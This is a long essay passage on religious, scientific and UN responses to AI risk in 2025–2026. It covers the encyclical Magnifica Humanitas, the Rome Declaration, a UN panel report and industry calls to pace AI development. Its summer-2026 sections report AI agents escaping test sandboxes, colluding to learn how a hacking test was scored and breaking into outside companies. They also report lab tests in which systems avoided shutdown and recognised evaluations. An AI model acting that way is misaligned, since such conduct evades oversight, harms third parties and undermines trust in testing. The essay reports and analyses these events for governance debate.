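A later Vatican document, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, came closer to the campaigners' language. In it, the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican on doctrine, warned that AGI could have "profound consequences that risk escaping human control". Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* called this the first substantial mention of AGI in official Church teaching, although *Antiqua et Nova* had already discussed the idea in two places.

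### American evangelicals and the race

On 21 May 2025 a group of American Christian leaders wrote to President Trump about AI. Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill* reported 18 signatories, led by Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez. Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign and Rodriguez had spoken at his 2017 inauguration, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The letter, titled *Christianity in the Age of AI*, is on a website of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

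The signatories told Trump that there was no alternative to winning the AI race ("We must win"), but they also warned about human survival. They wanted tools that cure diseases, not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked him to set up an advisory council, or use an existing body, so that people of faith and ethicists could help decide what AI should do.

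This was a sensible way to address a president who wanted to win, and a country can race towards better medical software without racing towards superintelligence. But the letter gives no guidance for when the two cannot be separated. If Chinese laboratories were about to build an uncontrollable machine, the president would have to choose between the signatories' two demands. By October Moore had chosen, at least formally, by signing the Statement's call for a prohibition.

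Faith leaders also wrote to Congress in 2025 about a more immediate question, whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI. In June, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. On 24 November, another group opposed a similar measure in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a non-profit that lobbies for AI safety rules.

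### Leo XIV's encyclical

Francis died in April 2025. His successor, Leo XIV, chose his name partly in memory of Leo XIII, who had written about workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV signed the encyclical, a formal letter setting out Church teaching, on 15 May 2026. This was 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on labour, *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican released the new encyclical on 25 May.

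The encyclical's best-known phrase, a call to "disarm AI", covers more than keeping AI out of weapons. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, Leo meant giving up the mentality of domination in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power. He criticised the "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" and the way a few private companies make decisions about AI for everyone. Unlike the evangelicals, who had told Trump to win the race with care, Leo objected to the desire to win it.

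Leo also discussed the Tower of Babel, the Genesis story in which people try to build a tower to heaven until God confuses their language and scatters them. A Vatican official later highlighted the encyclical's reference to Nehemiah, who organised the families of Jerusalem to repair the city wall together. The two stories suit an argument about power because both involve large building projects, but with different purposes and different people taking part.

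Leo opposed leaving lethal decisions to AI. He also warned of job losses and proposed retraining, new forms of taxation and sharing wealth more widely between countries. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) argued that retraining suits small-scale unemployment and would be useless if AI companies automated most jobs, as they hope to. This criticism of retraining is right. Taxation would still work if most people lost their jobs, but Leo did not specify any taxes.

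Leo did not mention AGI or superintelligence, or discuss the possibility that people might lose control of such a system. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Häggström called this omission a worse flaw than any in the encyclical's treatment of work. Transformer wrote that the text, with its attention to biased algorithms, water use and the control of data, sometimes read like a 2022 paper on AI ethics, and that it was softer than *Antiqua et Nova*. Transformer also quoted Dean Ball's complaint that Leo should have considered what people should do when they are "eclipsed as the smartest entities on the planet".

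The omission is odd because Leo accepted one of the main premises of the case for extinction risk. He wrote that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", since developers do not design every detail and only create a framework in which the intelligence "grows". A reader commenting on *Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* recognised the metaphor from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue that nobody can know what a grown system will want, a conclusion Leo did not draw.

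The same discussion offers a theological explanation, that an AI takeover is hard to reconcile with the Christian belief in a Second Coming. But the Vatican had discussed threats to humanity's survival 16 months earlier, so doctrine cannot have forbidden the subject. Leo may have thought other dangers were more certain. One reader of Transformer's article defended him on those grounds, arguing that warnings many people consider exaggerated could be counterproductive.

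A government that ended the race as Leo asked would probably also slow the development of superintelligence. But the encyclical contains no equivalent of a red line. A company could pay its taxes, respect privacy and refuse military contracts, and still build a system it could not control.

### An AI company at the launch

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for research into what happens inside AI models, appeared at the event where the Vatican presented the encyclical. Transformer called it "a worrying sign" that, in its view, Olah described the need to redistribute wealth across the world more clearly than Leo had.

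The Verge Today's *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions* (2026) called the partnership a strategic move by Anthropic, which had built its business on seeming more trustworthy than its competitors. The company had spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and the article suggested that a connection with another powerful institution could raise its standing and let it influence the Vatican's future recommendations.

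Launching a criticism of private power over AI alongside a co-founder of Anthropic, a company that has such power, plainly created a tension. But Anthropic's leaders often speak about the catastrophic risks of AI, so an encyclical written to their wishes would probably have mentioned those risks. A reader commenting on Transformer's article took a more cynical view, asking whether the head of an AI laboratory would prefer a text about water consumption or one requiring independent evaluation before any frontier model's release. That preference would explain why a company might welcome the encyclical, but it is not evidence that a company shaped it. The Vatican had its own reasons to invite the co-founder, since an appeal to disarm AI has to reach the people who build it.

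### The Nobel laureates' Rome Declaration

Seven weeks after the encyclical, the Vatican hosted a meeting that went much further on superintelligence. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War ran from 14 to 16 July 2026, with the first two days in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War initiated the meeting, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026); the Pope did not convene it. The Pugwash Conferences, the model for the scientists' dialogues on AI safety, helped to organise it.

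More than 200 laureates, scientists, diplomats, religious leaders and others attended the meeting. The Diocese of Hallam's *World leaders, Nobel laureates, AI experts to gather at Borgo Laudato si'* listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the expected participants. According to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the signatories included the Nobel Peace Prize winners Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese doctor.

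The participants presented their Rome Declaration at the city hall on 16 July. The text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has six principles, and two of them bear directly on superintelligence:

- No organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", and no government should permit it, without the means to monitor the systems and, if necessary, halt them.
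- Governments, companies and international organisations should "enable coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI by setting up shared mechanisms such as verification and evaluations.

One person's approval at each step might be enough to satisfy the first demand, a gap it shares with the Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement. The Declaration also does not specify who would judge whether the means of halting a system were good enough, although making that judgment is most of the problem. In the second demand, the signatories asked for mechanisms for a slowdown but did not say when to use them. This request was still more definite than anything in the encyclical about frontier AI, and staff of AI companies made a similar one later that month.

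Most of the Declaration is about nuclear weapons. The signatories called for the elimination of nuclear weapons and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists the treaty first. The signatories compared AI with nuclear weapons because both lead to an arms race in which each side's efforts to protect itself make everyone less safe.

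Leo was an inspiration and a host to the signatories. They borrowed his phrase "unarmed and disarming peace" and supported efforts "in the spirit of" his encyclical. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) credits the encyclical with inspiring the discussions, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reported that the organisers explicitly presented the gathering as following from it. Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, told Rome Reports, in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, that the laureates were an example of the "way of Nehemiah". The physicist Arthur McDonald said that many scientists had welcomed the encyclical as "a document for humanity", Catholic Review (2026) reported. The Declaration is not Church teaching, however. The participants adopted it in their own name, and Leo had not endorsed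 a slowdown of frontier AI in his encyclical.

### Would a safe superintelligence be acceptable?

The argument from dignity rests on the claim that a person's worth does not depend on what they can do or what others can get from them. Reducing a person to a score ignores that worth and is wrong even if the score is accurate. *Antiqua et Nova* applies this to social scoring, quoting Francis's demand that no one identify a person's uniqueness "with a set of data". On this view, governments should forbid such treatment now because AI makes it easy and common, whatever future models do.

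The argument from survival is that governments should limit the development of superintelligence, even if AI systems have not yet harmed anyone, because a failure to control it might be irreversible.

The arguments from human dignity and human survival support each other. Both count against autonomous weapons, a race between great powers and leaving decisions to a handful of companies. If people survived in a world where machines made every important decision, they would have lost control in the safety researchers' sense and much of their dignity in the Church's. The dignity argument also gives a reason, which the survival argument alone does not, why humanity should not give way to something more intelligent, as some enthusiasts would welcome. Someone who thinks each human life has its own worth can object to that outcome, while someone who values only the amount of intelligence in the world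 has no obvious grounds to do so.

The arguments about human dignity and human survival depend on different evidence. If superintelligence turned out to be 50 years away, the case for emergency limits on development would be much weaker, but a prisoner wrongly kept in jail because of an algorithm would still have the same complaint.

The survival and dignity arguments differ most clearly over a superintelligence proven to be safe, meaning that it would always obey people and they could always switch it off. Little of the survival argument would then apply, apart from the question of who gives the orders. The dignity argument would depend on how people used the system. The Church encourages science, so it might welcome a superintelligence that searched for cancer drugs. It would not welcome one that sentenced criminals or chose targets in war, even if the system made fewer mistakes than judges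 and soldiers, because *Antiqua et Nova* reserves moral responsibility for human beings.

Work is the hardest case, because a safe superintelligence might do every job better than people and give everyone a good income. The evangelicals who wrote to Trump thought that "virtually all religious traditions" warn against a world without the need for work. Häggström found Leo's defence of wage labour oversimplified, with some justification. If dignity does not depend on usefulness, it is hard to see why people would lose it along with their jobs, since children and pensioners have it too. A better reason for concern is that people whose labour nobody needs would depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the machines, though this is an objection to concentrated power more than to superintelligence.

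The October 2025 Statement covered the arguments about both survival and dignity. Its condition of scientific consensus on safety addresses the fear about survival, and its condition of public support lets people refuse even a safe system.

The arguments from dignity and survival can conflict over enforcement. MIRI's draft treaty would have governments track chips and interview researchers, which is easy to justify if the alternative is extinction. Someone who starts from dignity will be more suspicious of these measures. *Antiqua et Nova* condemns surveillance that exploits people, restricts their freedom or benefits a few at the expense of the many, and it requires public accountability, but it does not rule out all surveillance. A narrow inspection regime with independent oversight could meet that standard, but not if it were secret.

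### Do warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Some people concerned about AI's present harms argue that talk of extinction takes attention from people whom AI is already hurting, and that it suits technology companies. If they are right, religious leaders would weaken their defence of human dignity by adding warnings about superintelligence.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third used American participants, and the second was split evenly between Americans and Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that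 style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

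| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

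The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction theory predicts. The exception, in the second experiment, narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold but did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group there also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

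This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make ordinary readers care less about present harms. It does not settle whether years of warnings affect how governments and foundations spend their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites research arguing that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. Legislators have limited time for hearings, so they may have to choose among risks that a survey participant can worry about all at once.

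*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms needs more support. Investment in AI grew while such talk spread, but the popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. The claim also needs evidence that more investment leads people to neglect present harms. The paper concedes that some distraction is possible when speakers discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harm. The religious texts avoid this, since nearly all give more space to current harm.

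Warnings of extinction may also fail to move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They also report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, with news of suicides linked to AI. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups and wanted to find an effective message, but the result went against the one many in their movement preferred.

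The two studies are compatible, because a headline can convince people that AI is dangerous without prompting them to write to a legislator. Together they suggest that Leo lost little public support by leaving out extinction. He probably could also have included it without weakening his points about work and war.

### What governments did

Faith leaders twice got the outcome they wanted from Congress in 2025. On 1 July, eight days after the Logos & Sofia letter, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress also left a similar measure out of that year's defence act. State attorneys general and governors from both parties had also opposed the moratorium, and they had more influence over senators than a working group of clergy did. In December, however, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws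 in court.

*How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* reports that Chris MacKenzie, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought faith leaders had helped the group's work by speaking out. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since a Republican can more easily disagree with the president on AI alongside evangelical pastors than alongside AI researchers.

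The White House's AI Action Plan, released two months after the evangelicals' letter, focused on winning the AI race, a goal in the letter that the White House already shared. The plan also has a section on controlling AI systems, the letter's other concern, but there is no evidence that the letter influenced it.

The encyclical did not change the administration's policy. Eight days after its release, Trump signed an order on frontier models that provided for voluntary testing. Three days later, he signed a memorandum on federal AI contracts. Leo had asked that people, not machines, make lethal decisions, but under the memorandum, a company that required this in its contracts risked losing its federal business.

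## Summer 2026: scientific warnings, AI break-ins and appeals from inside the industry

A scientific panel appointed by the UN General Assembly warned governments about losing control of AI five weeks after the release of Leo XIV's encyclical, which had not discussed that risk. Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into other companies' systems, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies sent a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. The break-ins were new evidence of danger. The panel's report and the employees' letter contained little that specialists did not already know, and mattered mainly because of who wrote them.

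### The UN Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which governments set up to advise them, published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and include two Americans and two Chinese, the most the Assembly's rules allow. They took office in February and wrote the report in about six weeks, according to the launch transcript, the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. The co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, who had earlier helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Maria Ressa, who had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

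The Panel found that AI capabilities were improving quickly and perhaps accelerating. It cited a study that measured software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The length of tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. After a year, a system that began with one-hour tasks would be able to complete tasks of just over three hours at the slower rate, or eight hours at the faster rate. AI developers were reportedly already using AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, which some forecasters expected to speed up progress further.

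The Panel wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, which makes it harder to find out what they would do outside the laboratory. The Panel concluded that the gap between capabilities and ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It mentioned superintelligence only in a list of terms that people use for AI.

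The Panel used its freedom to go further than governments, as none of the Assembly's four texts on civilian AI had mentioned loss of control. But much of its evidence was familiar, because it relied repeatedly on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had also led and which the United States had declined to back in February.

At the launch, Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, described recursive self-improvement as one plausible scenario. He said progress might also stall, but some people in the companies thought AI could match the best human researchers within 18 months to two years. He saw it as his role to "raise a warning here that this could happen", although governments had twice removed early warning from their plans for the Panel.

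### Science without recommendations

As its mandate required, the Panel made no policy recommendations. A reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make its evidence less credible. Another reporter objected that climate scientists had described their problem for years with little effect. Bengio replied that facts should be kept separate from preferences, and that he and Ressa were free to campaign elsewhere.

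This division of labour is sensible because a government that dislikes a proposed treaty can still accept the evidence behind it. But it is hard to maintain when the co-chairs are well-known campaigners, and the Panel did not always do so. It wrote that agentic AI (systems that act on their own) "demands action", and that coordinated international action on shared standards could help avoid a race to the bottom.

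The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before making important decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. The dilemma weakens the case for waiting until the science is settled, but it doesn't show which precautions are worth taking.

### Criticism of the Panel's independence

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked how readers could know the Panel was independent. The Panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of improper influence. Dignum had served on the UN advisory group that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the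 idea. Publishing the declarations would be an easy remedy.

Tucker and colleagues also complained that the Panel had presented a consensus when its mandate was to document disagreement. Ressa had described the same process as a strength, saying that 40 scientists who have to agree move toward the centre, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Both descriptions can be right, because a consensus text is good evidence that a concern is widely shared but does not show which members thought catastrophe likely and which merely did not object to the word.

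Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear why the Panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They wrote that readers could not tell whether the emphasis reflected a considered judgement or simply who was on the Panel, because the Panel had not explained how it chose its topics. The request for an explanation is reasonable, but the emphasis is weaker than they suggest. Only two of the eight main findings are chiefly about testing and controlling advanced AI. The others cover topics such as the concentration of computing power, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights.

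In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the Panel wrote of models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" as if nobody had built them. Salvaggio argued that companies choose the training data, the goals and the release date, and that warnings about terrifyingly powerful AI give them free advertising. The point about responsibility is fair, and any law would have to name somebody to hold liable. But a system that resists being shut down is dangerous whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

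### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Panel presented its findings at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them that an experiment was being run on their societies "without a plan and without consent". IISD, which reports on UN negotiations, listed his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

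Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. These rankings do not clearly show a split over the shared-threat framing, because the safety option was broad. The consultation form, reproduced in a submission by the OECD (2026), asked respondents to choose up to four urgent priorities. The safety option was "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", a phrase used in earlier UN texts. A charity worried about biased hiring software and a scientist worried about extinction could both have chosen it.

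Governments had good reasons to want capacity. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that many countries depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control, and have to choose between closed American systems and open Chinese ones. They had seen the risk of this dependence in June, when a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues noted. A country that relied on those models for public services would have had no say in the decision.

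According to the Panel, most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they cannot check a warning about loss of control or help enforce an agreement. Funding for testing laboratories would improve both capacity and safety, unlike funding for data centres, which would mainly serve development.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divide between countries, human rights (especially children's) and the need for international cooperation. Their list, which appears in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, did not include loss of control. Ressa had told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but the governments there did not agree on any limit for frontier AI.

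### AI agents enter real companies' systems

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a test of their hacking ability.

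In an investigation published in August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Companies other than OpenAI were affected. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic blamed both the error and the models' behaviour, saying the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.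 Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

These incidents did not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The companies had asked the agents to hack, so the hacking itself was unsurprising, but they had not intended the agents to leave the test. Until then, the best-known evidence that AI systems would get around restrictions had come from laboratory experiments, where a sceptic could say that researchers had set up the result. In these incidents, several leading developers failed to contain their own systems, and outsiders were harmed.

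Officials could therefore point to real incidents with identifiable victims, without having to persuade anyone that superintelligence was near. In September, the Chinese committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework cited reports of models breaking out of test environments. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Descriptions of the same event suggested different remedies. CNN reported that two test models had escaped and hacked another company, while a policy discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues attributed the breach to OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models. The first description suggests a need for research on control, and the second for liability and better laboratory security. Both are accurate but incomplete, since nobody had instructed the agents to attack other companies, and people had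 built and run the test.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The technology blogger Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

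They warned that companies "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they called for neither a stop nor a pause, and argued that no single company or country could slow down alone. Clarke called the request vague. It did not specify which tools to build, how fast would be too fast, or who would decide. But preparing the tools in advance makes sense even for someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary, because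 governments could hardly invent a verification system during an emergency.

The letter contained no new measurements, but the people who wrote it had access to models that outsiders had not seen, which gives some weight to their judgement that automated research might be close. Its greater effect was political. Campaigners and academics had been asking for international limits for years, and opponents could answer that these critics did not understand the technology or wanted to hold it back, an answer that was much less convincing against the people building it.

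OpenAI supported the letter as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to "pace the rate of AI advancement" and offered to help with work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A company can therefore stop briefly by itself after an accident, but a long pause is harder because competitors would use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

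### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, backed the call. In November, Amodei set out detailed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

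Such a wait could slow progress considerably. If a laboratory needed 120 days to produce each much stronger model and could do nothing useful towards the next one during the wait, each cycle would take 180 to 210 days, so progress would slow by between a third and roughly two-fifths. In practice, staff would use the time to prepare, and the effect would be smaller.

Critics suspected the companies of seeking rules that suited them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry getting the government to regulate in its favour. Vice President Vance had raised a similar suspicion in Paris. A compulsory wait might indeed help whichever company is already ahead. Anthropic had also asked that summer for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model), which would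 have protected its business as well as public safety.

Amodei's defenders can reply that his rules would be hardest on the companies with the most advanced models, including his own, and that rivals with different commercial interests supported the slowdown. People with no AI company to protect, including the Nobel laureates who met in Rome in July, had wanted something similar. It is also poor advertising for a company to admit that its product has broken into another company, and the admission may lead to a lawsuit.

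Nobody can observe the executives' motives, so examining the rules they propose is more useful. A rule designed for safety should apply only to the few developers of the most capable models, let someone outside the industry set its thresholds, and allow officials to stop the proposer's own work. Amodei's plan met the last condition by letting the government block training. The July letter cannot be tested this way because its signatories did not propose a rule.

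## The United Nations in September 2026

World leaders met in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate soon after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development. In the two weeks from 14 September, senior UN officials gave warnings that had until then come mostly from scientists and campaigners, and 22 leaders signed a joint statement, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The United States and China, which build most frontier AI, did not sign it, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

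### Warnings from UN officials

On 14 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to governments and AI developers about "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). He urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers knew how to make it safe. Two weeks later, Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) repeated the demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute.

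In a speech to the Human Rights Council, Türk also said that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". According to GDN Online, he did not explain how, and a spokesperson mentioned failures that could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, which would be disastrous but far short of extinction. The speech was still a change for the UN's human rights work, since rights groups had earlier wanted its texts on AI to address dangers such as predictive policing. Türk had won a new four-year term in July despite Russian and American opposition, so he perhaps had little American support to lose.

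Secretary-General António Guterres took up Amodei's proposal on 16 September. He told reporters that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Associated Press report *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (AsiaOne, 2026). He wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. Asked whether the coming week would be a good time for a summit, he said there was no time to prepare one, but that "a serious international summit" would make sense later.

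He also named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a New York University analysis. The term "runaway AI" is close in meaning to "loss of control".

On 21 September the UN's Scientific Panel warned in a short brief on AI agents that current safeguards were "unravelling". The brief described July's break-in at Hugging Face. The Panel's mandate did not include early warning, but the Panel could choose the subjects of its briefs and used that freedom to issue this warning.

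The next day, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to the leaders (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The phrase resembles "Pacing the Frontier", the title of the July letter by AI company employees. A year earlier, Guterres had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. Now he also wanted the world to manage the speed of AI development, though he had no power to enforce this.

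AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. The count is good evidence that leaders were paying attention to AI, but it is a poor guide to what they feared. Many who talked about human control meant control of weapons. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, warned that AI might soon decide what happens on the battlefield. A law that kept soldiers in charge of drones would address that fear, but it would do nothing about an AI system that escaped from a laboratory.

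### What the leaders asked for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led the joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories began by saying that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and getting into real-world systems without permission, and that leading scientists and executives feared people would not be able to manage the risks in time. The text mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, so leaders could sign it without taking a position on either.

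The main principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The leaders did not define these terms, but on a natural reading, direction means that people choose what a system is for, oversight means that they can see what it is doing, and control means that they can correct it or shut it down. Engineers could have direction and oversight without control if they set an agent's task and read its logs while it copied itself to computers they could not reach. The wording is stronger than that of the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which governments promised to promote only oversight. However, the leaders did not specify whose duty it is to keep control. They then made three requests, each to a different group.

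The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by experts with sufficient access. Only governments can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the signatories did not promise to do so. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the Call as urging binding safety measures, which is a generous reading. The text also leaves open what should happen to a model that fails and who decides how much access is sufficient.

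The word "deployment" is another weakness. A rule about testing models before release would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they escaped during a test. It also would not clearly cover a company that used its newest model only internally, to design the next one, which is how recursive self-improvement would probably begin.

**Shared reporting of incidents.** Under the Call, governments and regional organisations were to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region had access to expertise and trusted evaluation. For example, if an AI agent got into a Canadian hospital's computers through a flaw in widely used software, a report from Canada would let hospitals in Kenya fix the same flaw. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed the Call, disclosed on 23 September that an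 OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. The leaders did not define a serious incident or set a time limit for reporting one.

**A possible international institution.** The leaders asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Under the Call, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states, whereas the Venice scientists' plan of 2024 would have required the developer to prove its system safe. For example, if the institution had set a threshold for AI that can do most of a laboratory's research, and a company crossed it in March, states might meet in April and the company could keep training in the meantime. A guaranteed meeting would still help in an emergency, because governments would not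 first have to agree on where to hold it.

The Call contains no ban, no limit on recursive self-improvement and no deadline. The signatories almost certainly knew of these ideas, since the Global Call for AI Red Lines had set a deadline of the end of 2026 and Türk had asked for such a limit a week earlier.

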